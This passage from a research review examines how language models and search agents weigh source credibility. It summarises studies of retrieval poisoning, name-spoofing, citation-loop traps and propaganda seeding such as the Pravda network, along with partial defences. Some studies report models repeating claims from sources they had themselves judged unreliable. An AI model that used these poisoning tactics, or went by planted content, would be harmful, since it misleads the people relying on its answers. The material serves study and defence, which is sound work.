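This is backwards by Goldman's argument about copies, because a second user might have added evidence and a second copy could not. Someone who wants to mislead the model might only need a text that appears twice in its search results, even if its source isn't respectable. The next section covers experiments that plant false documents.

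Telling models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, meaning further training, on one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to match the teacher's answer probabilities. The student's training minimised

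0.2 × D(teacher on plain pair, student on plain pair) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain pair, student on repeated pair)

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The first term preserves the model's original preferences. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when one of the records appears twice.

The training used only newspapers and private people as sources, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. When the fine-tuned model was also prompted to consider credibility, the effect of repetition in contests between an agency and an unattributed record fell 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. In contests between an agency and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Gemma's original preference for the agency in those contests was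 3.4 points, about a tenth of the original effect of repetition.

Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the remedy would work outside their simple setting, where the copies were identical tables and the models couldn't reason before answering. Copies on the web are often paraphrases. The training also teaches a model to discount repetition, which is easier than recognising when two similar reports are independent.

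### Stated judgements and actual choices

An overseer who asks a model which sources it considers credible may get an answer that doesn't match the model's choices. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models about 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference pointed the same way as its earlier choices but was stronger, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way. The models also agreed with one another more in their statements than in their choices.

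Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a more worrying gap in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy). They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular sources, and gave each document a matching web address. The reliable sources were Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The others were the forums Reddit and 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling conspiracy texts with no named author. Every model they tested could correctly identify the more reliable sources.

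The test has three tasks. In the first, a model gets a question that only an untrustworthy document answers, and should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give conflicting answers. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything that comes only from the unreliable document. In each task, the prompt warns the model to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of failure rates across sources, in percent.

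| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a lone untrustworthy document | 99–100 | 99–100 | 37–71 |
| Choose between conflicting documents | 10–34 | 1–28 | 3–29 |
| Keep unreliable material out of a summary | 20–79 | 41–87 | 5–67 |

The models were much better at choosing the more reliable of two documents than at rejecting an unreliable document presented alone. They could rank the sources but still repeated claims they had no good reason to believe. When fan fiction was the only source, a model that treated it as worthless evidence would have said "I don't know." OpenAI's o3 almost never did, although it writes out its reasoning before it answers and was among the best at choosing between two documents.

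Reasoning models generally did better than other models, but larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones in the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified a bad source but later failed to account for it. In one case, it identified a fan fiction story as non-factual in its reasoning, but its final summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

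Ahdritz and Kleiman also used real news articles. They paired Reuters reports with reports on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradiction about a trivial detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini's failure rate was 24 percent, compared with an average of 9 percent on the synthetic documents. One likely reason is that both articles in a pair read like news, while a synthetic 4chan post is easy to tell from an encyclopaedia entry by its style. If so, some of the models' success on the synthetic documents came from style rather than the source label. Gemini often answered "I don't know" to the news questions, even though it could explain that Reuters was the more trustworthy source.

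Other researchers have compared models' ratings of real publishers with those of human experts. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) reports that Yang and Menczer found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and the experts'. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues compared three models with rating services such as NewsGuard and found that the models associated credibility with particular linguistic features. The SMeL Test shows that a model might not act on its ratings even if they matched the experts' perfectly.

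### Real publishers

An overseer could supply the ratings herself. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 611 claims that professional fact-checkers had judged and for which Google's top ten results included pages on both sides. Models were given a description of each publisher's record from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. When the models answered directly, the descriptions raised Llama-3.1's accuracy from 71.4 to 73.2 percent and Mistral's from 77.6 to 79.9 percent. These gains are small. Most of the claims were false, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 79.5 percent. A measure that weights true and false claims equally also rose by only about two points for each model.

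Using the ratings earlier in the process worked less well. Removing pages from low-rated publishers made almost no difference to these two models, and ranking passages partly by credibility made their answers worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a highly credible page may contain little information about the claim in question. The people who annotated the dataset also had trouble with sources, and rated as trustworthy 69.8 percent of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged.

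*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with real outlets' names. In one experiment, models chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 news events. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted with the names, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. An instruction not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

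Khan and colleagues found some sensible preferences. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19 percent of the time when they were about computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. Models often treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave its founding year or the number of years since then.

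### Agents that choose worse items

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched the web themselves. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. A separate model, which could not see an item's source, judged which of the user's requirements each item met.

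The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met exactly one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it disfavoured, the agent selected the worse item a median of 68 percent of the time across models and types of request. The median was 2 percent with the sites reversed and 19 percent with two neutral sites. In another test, the researchers swapped the site names on items that met the same requirements. For every model and type of request, the agent selected an item more often under a preferred site's name, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

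A site's reputation can be legitimate evidence when a listing is incomplete. If a user wants a cheap product and the listing gives no price, it makes sense to consider which shop is usually cheaper. Song and colleagues tested this with five models by adding the same acceptable price to both products. All five models' site preferences weakened, but they still chose the preferred site's product 59 to 94 percent of the time.

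Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80 percent of training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time between equally good products. When its name appeared on the better product half the time, they showed no preference. The same balanced training removed most of an existing preference for Amazon. A model's prior about a source may therefore reflect a real pattern in its training data, but it can persist where the pattern no longer holds. Later experiments test whether models can learn from a track record they see while working.

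### Labels that anyone can write

In the swapping experiments, the models' choices followed the false labels. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest website could exploit this by using a name that resembles a trusted one, because models seem to recognise a source partly by the wording of its name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when given the full name, but only 53 percent when given the organisation's real handle on X, @apfactcheck.

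Even a simple label such as "document" can make a claim somewhat more influential. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models two sets of multiple-choice questions, along with an answer from either the user or a document. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant strengthened this tendency. But when the assertions were more detailed and specific to the question, users and documents had almost the same influence.

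The source of an assertion affected the model's answer less than whether the prompt contained an assertion at all. When a model's own answer was wrong and the prompt supplied the right one, the model adopted it 78 to 90 percent of the time on average. When its own answer was right and the prompt supplied a wrong one, it kept its answer only 31 to 41 percent of the time. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of correct, incorrect and conflicting assertions, which raised its accuracy when the prompt contained a wrong assertion from 10.7 to 51.7 percent. But the share of valid corrections it accepted fell from 92 to 65 percent, so part of the gain came from the model resisting assertions in general.

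*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a similar test with a lookup tool. A false answer influenced most models only a little more when they got it from the tool themselves than when a user said the tool had given it. A user who falsely claims to quote a database may therefore have most of the influence that the database itself would have.

### Giving the model a reliability figure

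Some experiments tell the model how accurate a source is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, models followed a source's false claim more often when the prompt described the source as having been more accurate in the past. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) shows how much this response varies. Its prompts attributed a wrong answer to a source described as correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The table shows what percentage of the time each model gave in to the wrong answer.

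| Model | Source "20% reliable" | "50% reliable" | "90% reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma responded strongly to the source's stated reliability, while Claude responded only when it was high. Qwen seems to have ignored it, since it followed a source described as right 20 percent of the time about as often as one described as right 90 percent of the time. GPT's low, nearly constant rate of following the source is harder to interpret. On a yes/no question, a model that is 99 percent sure of its answer should keep it even if an independent source that is right 90 percent of the time disagrees, because the odds still favour the model's answer by 11 to 1. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* therefore does not show which model trusted the source by the right amount, since that also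 depends on how confident each model was in its own answer.

In both studies, the model only had to read the figure in the prompt. A dishonest laboratory could print a high figure in its report.

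## Experiments that plant false documents in what a model retrieves

A dishonest laboratory can print a flattering reliability figure in its report and publish the report where an overseer's AI model will find it. Researchers call the second tactic *retrieval poisoning*. Experiments with it usually require more of a model than the label tests do, because the model often has to find the evidence itself and decide when it has seen enough.

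*PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, let an attacker add five texts per question to a collection of 2.7 million. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer 97 percent of the time. It passed only five texts to the model for each question, so the planted ones could fill every place, leaving the model with only its own knowledge to check the false claim against. The result shows how easily an attacker can control what a model reads, but not how well the model would weigh a false source against true ones.

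### One false article at the top of the results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, left the true evidence where models could find it. They used GPT-5 to generate four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and designed 43 percent of the sites to have low credibility. No model could know these worlds from its training. Shah and Ozgur also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

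Shah and Ozgur ran six OpenAI models as agents that could search, read any article in the results, and continue for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first set of search results and changed nothing else.

One question was about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles on different kinds of site gave the right figure, $2.5 million. The planted article, on a site with low credibility, gave $8.7 million. If four of the correct articles were independent and each had a reliability of 0.75, they would multiply the odds in favor of $2.5 million by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The planted article would need a reliability of almost 0.99 to offset them.

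| Model | Accuracy without the planted article (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The agents made only slightly more tool calls when the planted article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 per question without it and 6.61 with it. The agents also had to state their confidence, which stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article, and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

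The questions were answerable, for five reasons:

- Several independent articles supported each true claim, while the planted claim typically appeared in only one.
- The planted article relied on studies, statistics or quotations that no other article mentioned.
- Some publishers produced much more poor or contradictory material than others.
- Citations between articles gave clues to where claims came from.
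- No single article contained the whole answer, so an agent had to read several anyway.

People using the same search tool scored 98 percent without the planted article and 93 percent with it. The test used only 50 questions from one world, and people answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time. Shah and Ozgur present the scores only as a check that the questions could be solved.

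The experiment has other limits. The newest model in it, GPT-5, was over a year old by late 2026. The prompt told agents to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible, but gave them no procedure for doing so, and products may have better instructions. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high rank as a sign of quality, but they tested only the top position, so their results can't show whether rank mattered. Even without the planted article, GPT-5 missed a third of the questions, partly because it had difficulty combining evidence from several articles.

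### Research agents

A *research agent* plans a series of searches, collects evidence and writes up its conclusions, often as a long report with citations. An official who wanted to know about the bread additive might well use one.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents with newer models on 100 tasks. In one task, the agent had to identify which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document stated the answer, but an agent could work it out from certificates and delivery records, or separately from accounts and gate logs. The researchers then added one short trade-press review that named a different supplier.

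| Model | Accuracy without the false document (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Correct answers that switched to the false one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

These agents could do the tasks, since they had solved most of them before the false document arrived. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell in a different agent system, from 70 to 22 percent.

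Planted documents also mislead systems that write long reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, created 5,933 misleading documents for 100 research tasks. One set described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program. The researchers tested two open-source research systems with three models each, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports were misled without planted documents, but an average of 54.7 percent were with one document and 58.3 percent with five. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three.

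An attacker may not need a website, because deep-research agents also cite pages that members of the public can add to, such as Reddit threads. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined these citations in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. For 176 questions on subjects such as restaurants, investments and cancelling subscriptions, such pages made up 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations but 0.4 percent of OpenAI Deep Research's. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling an Xfinity subscription 19 times. A report with many citations may therefore depend heavily on a few pages that outsiders can influence.

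Those percentages measure exposure, not successful deception. Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning only on open systems running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and simulated the changes to avoid polluting the real web. The attacker controlled one short addition to one page that the system often retrieved. Co-STORM, one of the systems tested, retrieved the altered page in 60.6 percent of runs, and 30.7 percent of all its reports mentioned the attacker's invented product or service.

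### Three ways to reach a false answer

An agent may accept a false document because it stops searching before it finds contrary evidence, because it retrieves contrary evidence but doesn't notice the conflict, or because it compares the sources and trusts the wrong one. An agent that stops too early needs to search more, but more searching won't necessarily help an agent that already has the contrary evidence.

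*DRNOISE* gives a formula that separates finding contrary evidence from using it. Let r be the probability that an agent retrieves enough true records to refute the false claim before it stops. Its chance of giving the false answer is then

(1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁

where d₀ is the chance of a false answer if the agent hasn't retrieved a refutation, and d₁ is the chance if it has. More searching raises r, while noticing conflicts and judging sources better both lower d₁.

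### Stopping too early

GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and the number of runs that retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16 out of 100. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, it could usually handle the conflict, solving 91 of 100 tasks with the false document included and all 100 without it.

An agent that always answers correctly once it has the refutation can still fail often if it stops searching early. Suppose it has seen the false claim and needs m more steps to refute it, but stops before each step with probability s. It will then give the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^m. With five steps and a 20 percent chance of stopping before each, this is 67 percent. Allowing the agent more searches would not help, because it stops before it needs them.

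Timing also mattered in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 percent of reports when the misleading documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5 percent when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that reads a false claim early may still find evidence that leads it to reject the claim.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's efforts to check. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 11,000 runs in which an attacker controlled some of what an agent's tools returned. In some runs, the attacker had seeded a database of real papers with invented ones that cited one another in a loop. The five main models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, entered the loops in 59.1 percent of these runs and then spent about half of their steps or more inside them. A model's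 resistance to false claims did not predict whether it would avoid the loops. Software that traces claims to their origins, as Forethought proposes, would need to detect such loops early.

### Failing to notice a conflict

Too little searching can't explain all of GPT-5.4's errors. In every run with the false document, its searches also returned at least one true record. Of the 16 runs that retrieved a complete chain, at least ten still ended in the false answer, a much higher failure rate than when the model received all the records at once.

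One likely reason is that the conflict was hard to notice. The false document stated an answer directly, while the true records contradicted it only when an agent put them together. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that directly stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. Some of this gain may have come from the answer being easier to find.

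Models can often recognise a false document when someone asks them to check it. Before their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search examine every document, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of these models then served in the research agents that adopted the false conclusions. Because the researchers had revised or discarded any document that fooled one of the five, the check doesn't show that the models would catch every falsehood. Still, the result resembles that of the SMeL Test, in which models could identify unreliable sources but still repeated their claims.

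### Trusting the wrong source

Agents take some account of who appears to have written a document. In the open-source systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, false conclusions succeeded 61.0 percent of the time when attributed to prestigious institutions and 46.2 percent when attributed to obscure ones. Gemini Deep Research was much more sensitive to prestige, with rates of 54 percent and 8 percent. In the open-source systems, success also varied with format, at 61.0 percent for documents that looked like research papers, 53.0 percent for blogs, 44.0 percent for news articles and 37.5 percent for social media posts.

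Such preferences make sense when source labels are accurate, but here the attacker chose the labels. Labeling the source as less credible also gave only limited protection in *DRNOISE*. GPT-5.4 abandoned 84.0 percent of its correct answers when the false claim was attributed to a trade publication and 82.7 percent when it was attributed to an official audit report. It still abandoned 54.3 percent when the claim was attributed to an anonymous forum post, even though the true records were available.

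The rank of the planted documents in the search results had almost no effect in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. False conclusions succeeded 66.2 percent of the time when the documents were at the top of the list and 64.5 percent when they were at the bottom. This is evidence against Shah and Ozgur's suspicion about rank, at least for research agents that read many results.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on requests for product recommendations. The false claims about invented brands stayed the same, but some pages only asserted them while others added ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm them. The agents got worse at recognising the false evidence as this apparent support increased. All the extra support came from the attacker, so it deserved no more weight than the repeated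 records in the previous section.

Agents may also undervalue careful sources. Zhan and colleagues found that models wrongly rejected 14.5 percent of true claims when they were worded cautiously ("results suggest") and 6.8 percent when the same claims were worded confidently. These rates appear to represent only about ten and five errors, so the difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real, a source could lose influence by being honest about its uncertainty.

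### Partial defences

The simplest defence is to tell the model to verify its evidence. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to do this raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two more specific instructions, to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote the specific instructions knowing what the false documents looked like, so an overseer facing an unknown attack should expect a smaller improvement.

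Zhu and colleagues tried a similar instruction and also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. The table shows how often reports from one of the open-source systems still adopted the false conclusion.

| Defence | Range across three models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76 |
| Instruction to verify evidence | 37–57 |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58 |
| Both | 15–62 |

Using both defences worked best for two of the models but worse than either defence alone for the third, Intern-S1-Pro. The second agent used the same model and searched the same poisoned collection, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them. An overseer who uses one model to check another should therefore try to give the checker separate evidence.

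Bi and colleagues also found that warnings made agents check more, but an agent that had already accepted a false claim rarely dropped it after checking. Excluding pages the public can edit stopped the attacks Zhang and colleagues studied, but it made the reports worse, since those pages often contain useful advice. Other systems keep all the documents and weight them by estimated reliability, which a later section covers.

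### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer models resist some attacks better. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of their study with five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When half of the retrieved passages were false, these models gave confident wrong verdicts 42.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 58.4 percent for the older five. In *DenialRAG* (August 2026), all five kinds of attack worked less well on leading models than on cheaper ones, by varying amounts. But in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (October 2026), attacks that fed false information to trading agents succeeded about as often against GPT-5 (45 percent) as against the older GPT-4o (44 percent).

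A model's accuracy with good documents is a poor guide to how it will handle bad ones. All five models in *RAGStress* (October 2026) scored between 98.6 and 100 percent when the documents were correct. Factual errors and contradictions reduced their scores by 10 to 71 percentage points, and several models did worse than with no documents. Having more knowledge of its own didn't reliably help a model either. One model scored 4.5 points higher than another without documents but was 45 points less robust when the documents were corrupted.

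The amount of false evidence sometimes matters more than it did for Zhu and colleagues. *In RAG We Trust?* (September 2026) altered passages after the system had retrieved them. Altering one passage fooled the models 35.7 percent of the time, altering two fooled them 54.0 percent of the time, and altering three 72.0 percent, compared with 0.4 percent when nothing was altered. The amount probably mattered more here because altering a passage can remove true evidence as well as add a falsehood, whereas Zhu and colleagues left the true evidence in place. The models also declined to answer twice as often with three altered passages as with none, so they may sometimes have detected a problem.

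Fixed tests may understate the danger from an attacker who can adjust to an agent's behaviour. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attacker in November. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 88 percent to between 9 and 21 percent, while GLM-5.1's fell from 92 percent to near 80 percent in most cases.

Even true documents can mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (August 2026) added accurate evidence about a question close to the one the agent had to answer, which lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 points. On one test, Tongyi Deep Research lost 17.3 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3, although they scored similarly without the added evidence. The search results listed the added documents in every run examined, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in two. A source reliability score would not have helped Tongyi,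 because the documents were accurate but answered a different question.

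## What is observed in AI search and chat products

In the planted-document experiments, researchers wrote the false document and usually made sure the model would find it. A real propagandist has to get pages past a commercial search engine and any filters the company has added. Audits of finished products show how often propagandists succeed, but much less about why, because auditors see the question, the answer and the citations but not the pages the system read and ignored.

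### The Pravda network

The best-studied real adversary is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mostly translate and republish material from other pro-Kremlin sources. The rating service NewsGuard says in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 but spread 207 false claims. That is about 17,000 articles per claim, and by Goldman's argument the copies add no evidence.

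*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, NewsGuard, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33 percent of the time. NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 claims, with three differently worded prompts per claim, for a total of 450 prompts. The chatbots debunked the claim 48 percent of the time and gave no response 18 percent of the time, according to the text of the report in the AI Incident Database.

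A second audit found a much lower rate a few weeks later. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim.

The two audits differed less on how often chatbots cited the network. Daly reports in *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots* that 56 of the 450 answers in NewsGuard's test (12 percent) linked to Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues found such links in 34 of 416 answers (8 percent), but only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim.

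### How the prompts produce the difference

NewsGuard's "innocent" prompts are neutral questions about a false claim, its "leading" prompts are worded as if the claim were true, and its "malign" prompts imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. A chatbot may write the article a propagandist requests even if it can identify the claim as false, so malign prompts mainly test which requests it will comply with and provide little evidence about which sources it treats as reliable.

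These prompts could account for most of the gap. Of the 450 answers, 150 were responses to malign prompts and 151 repeated a false claim, so the total alone doesn't rule out that almost every failure came from malign prompts. Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that innocent and leading prompts also produced misinformation, but the overall rate doesn't show how much.

Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral yes/no questions, such as whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard replies that some real users have agendas, and that it tests claims in the month they are spreading. Later replications find fewer failures partly because journalists have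 debunked the claims by then.

A July 2026 test helps distinguish between these explanations. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. They used no malign prompts.

| Audit | Kinds of prompt | Answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malign | 450 | 33.6% repeated the claim |
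| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Neutral | 416 | 5.0% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Neutral and leading | 180 | 6.7% did not challenge the claim |

The low rate in the last row is consistent with malign prompts causing much of the difference, although the chatbots were also newer. NPR counted 12 of the 180 answers as complete failures, meaning that they never challenged the claim. About three-quarters clearly debunked it, so nearly a fifth were muddled. Each narrative accounts for 12 answers, so one or two difficult narratives could have produced most of the complete failures.

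Chatbots did better than search engines in the test described in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). On 18 of 120 first pages of search results, the only relevant links repeated the false claim being tested. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries were mostly right, while most of Bing's failed.

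A chatbot's rate of false answers also depends on how often it declines to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's yearly test rose from 18 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, but a year later they answered every prompt. Some of the increase may therefore come from chatbots answering questions they would once have declined, rather than from worse judgement of sources.

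### Gaps in good coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Three of their questions concerned widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five questions concerned details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers to these cited it. The other 14 citations came from five questions based on NewsGuard's prompts. If the network had manipulated the models broadly, the researchers would have expected citations on every kind of question.

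Later evidence partly supports this explanation. Morgan Wack and colleagues found that models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of the others, as Abu-Fadel reports. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

An attacker can also exploit a data void deliberately by choosing a topic that nobody else has covered. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page and mainstream assistants repeated it as fact within a day. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but think a network doing so would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes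 almost everything. Whether or not a void is targeted, the model may be left with a single untrustworthy source, which models in the SMeL Test often failed to reject.

Propaganda can also reach a model through a more reputable source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia articles and the user-written Community Notes on X cite Pravda sites. A system that blocked the network but treated Wikipedia as reliable could still pick up the network's claims. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had not published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine.

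### Attribution in news answers

Attribution errors are common in ordinary news answers too. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC. Journalists judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to common news questions, without knowing which assistant wrote each one.

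AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the assistants' answers and a major accuracy problem in 20 percent. Sourcing was the larger weakness, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 percent of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. The overall results were slightly better than in a BBC study eight months earlier.

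This sourcing rate measures whether an answer correctly shows where its information came from, not whether the source is reliable. An answer that accurately quoted a Pravda site could pass the attribution check, and a true statement with the wrong link would fail it. Correct attribution still matters to an overseer, because a source's track record doesn't help in judging a claim if the system credits that claim to the wrong source.

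The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A different study that year tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The 90 percent figure combines three kinds of failure, so it can't be compared with the EBU's sourcing rate.

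### Curated retrieval against open web search

One way to avoid bad sources is to let a system read only documents that experts have approved. Einarsson and colleagues tested this on a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before a referendum on whether Iceland should resume membership talks. They generated 287 questions from the public debate, and a Gemini model answered each one twice, once using only the service's archive of about 670 expert-written answers and once searching the web with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

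Five social science students with knowledge of EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They scored each answer on seven criteria and separately flagged any cited source they thought unfit. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag an archive article only as outdated, because editors had already approved it.

| | Curated archive | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
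| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Factually accurate, if it addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Used relevant sources, if it addressed the question | 78% | 65% |

Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. About 10 percent of citations were flagged, and web answers cited 5.8 sources on average. If each citation had an independent 10 percent chance of a flag, about 46 percent of answers would have had at least one. The actual figure was 35 percent, so flagged sources tended to appear in the same answers.

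The curated archive, which dated from 2011 to 2013, covered much less than the web, though the model usually flagged insufficient material. Based on the table, 100 questions would produce roughly 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers from the archive, compared with 78 and 14 from the web. Web search adds about four accurate answers for each extra inaccurate one. An official might accept that for background reading, but not for a decision where one false answer could do more harm than four true ones would do good. These estimates are approximate because the two modes answered different sets of questions and their difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

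The study also doesn't measure how much more trustworthy the archive was, since reviewers had no option to call its articles untrustworthy. They knew which mode had produced each answer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers. Among the web answers, though, flagged sources were no more common in badly written or off-topic answers than in others, so someone who checked only how well an answer read would miss many of the bad sources.

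### What developers tell their models

NPR quotes the latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, as telling them to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. An Anthropic spokesman told NPR that the company designs Claude to give accurate, balanced information and to point out when claims are disputed, or when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint.

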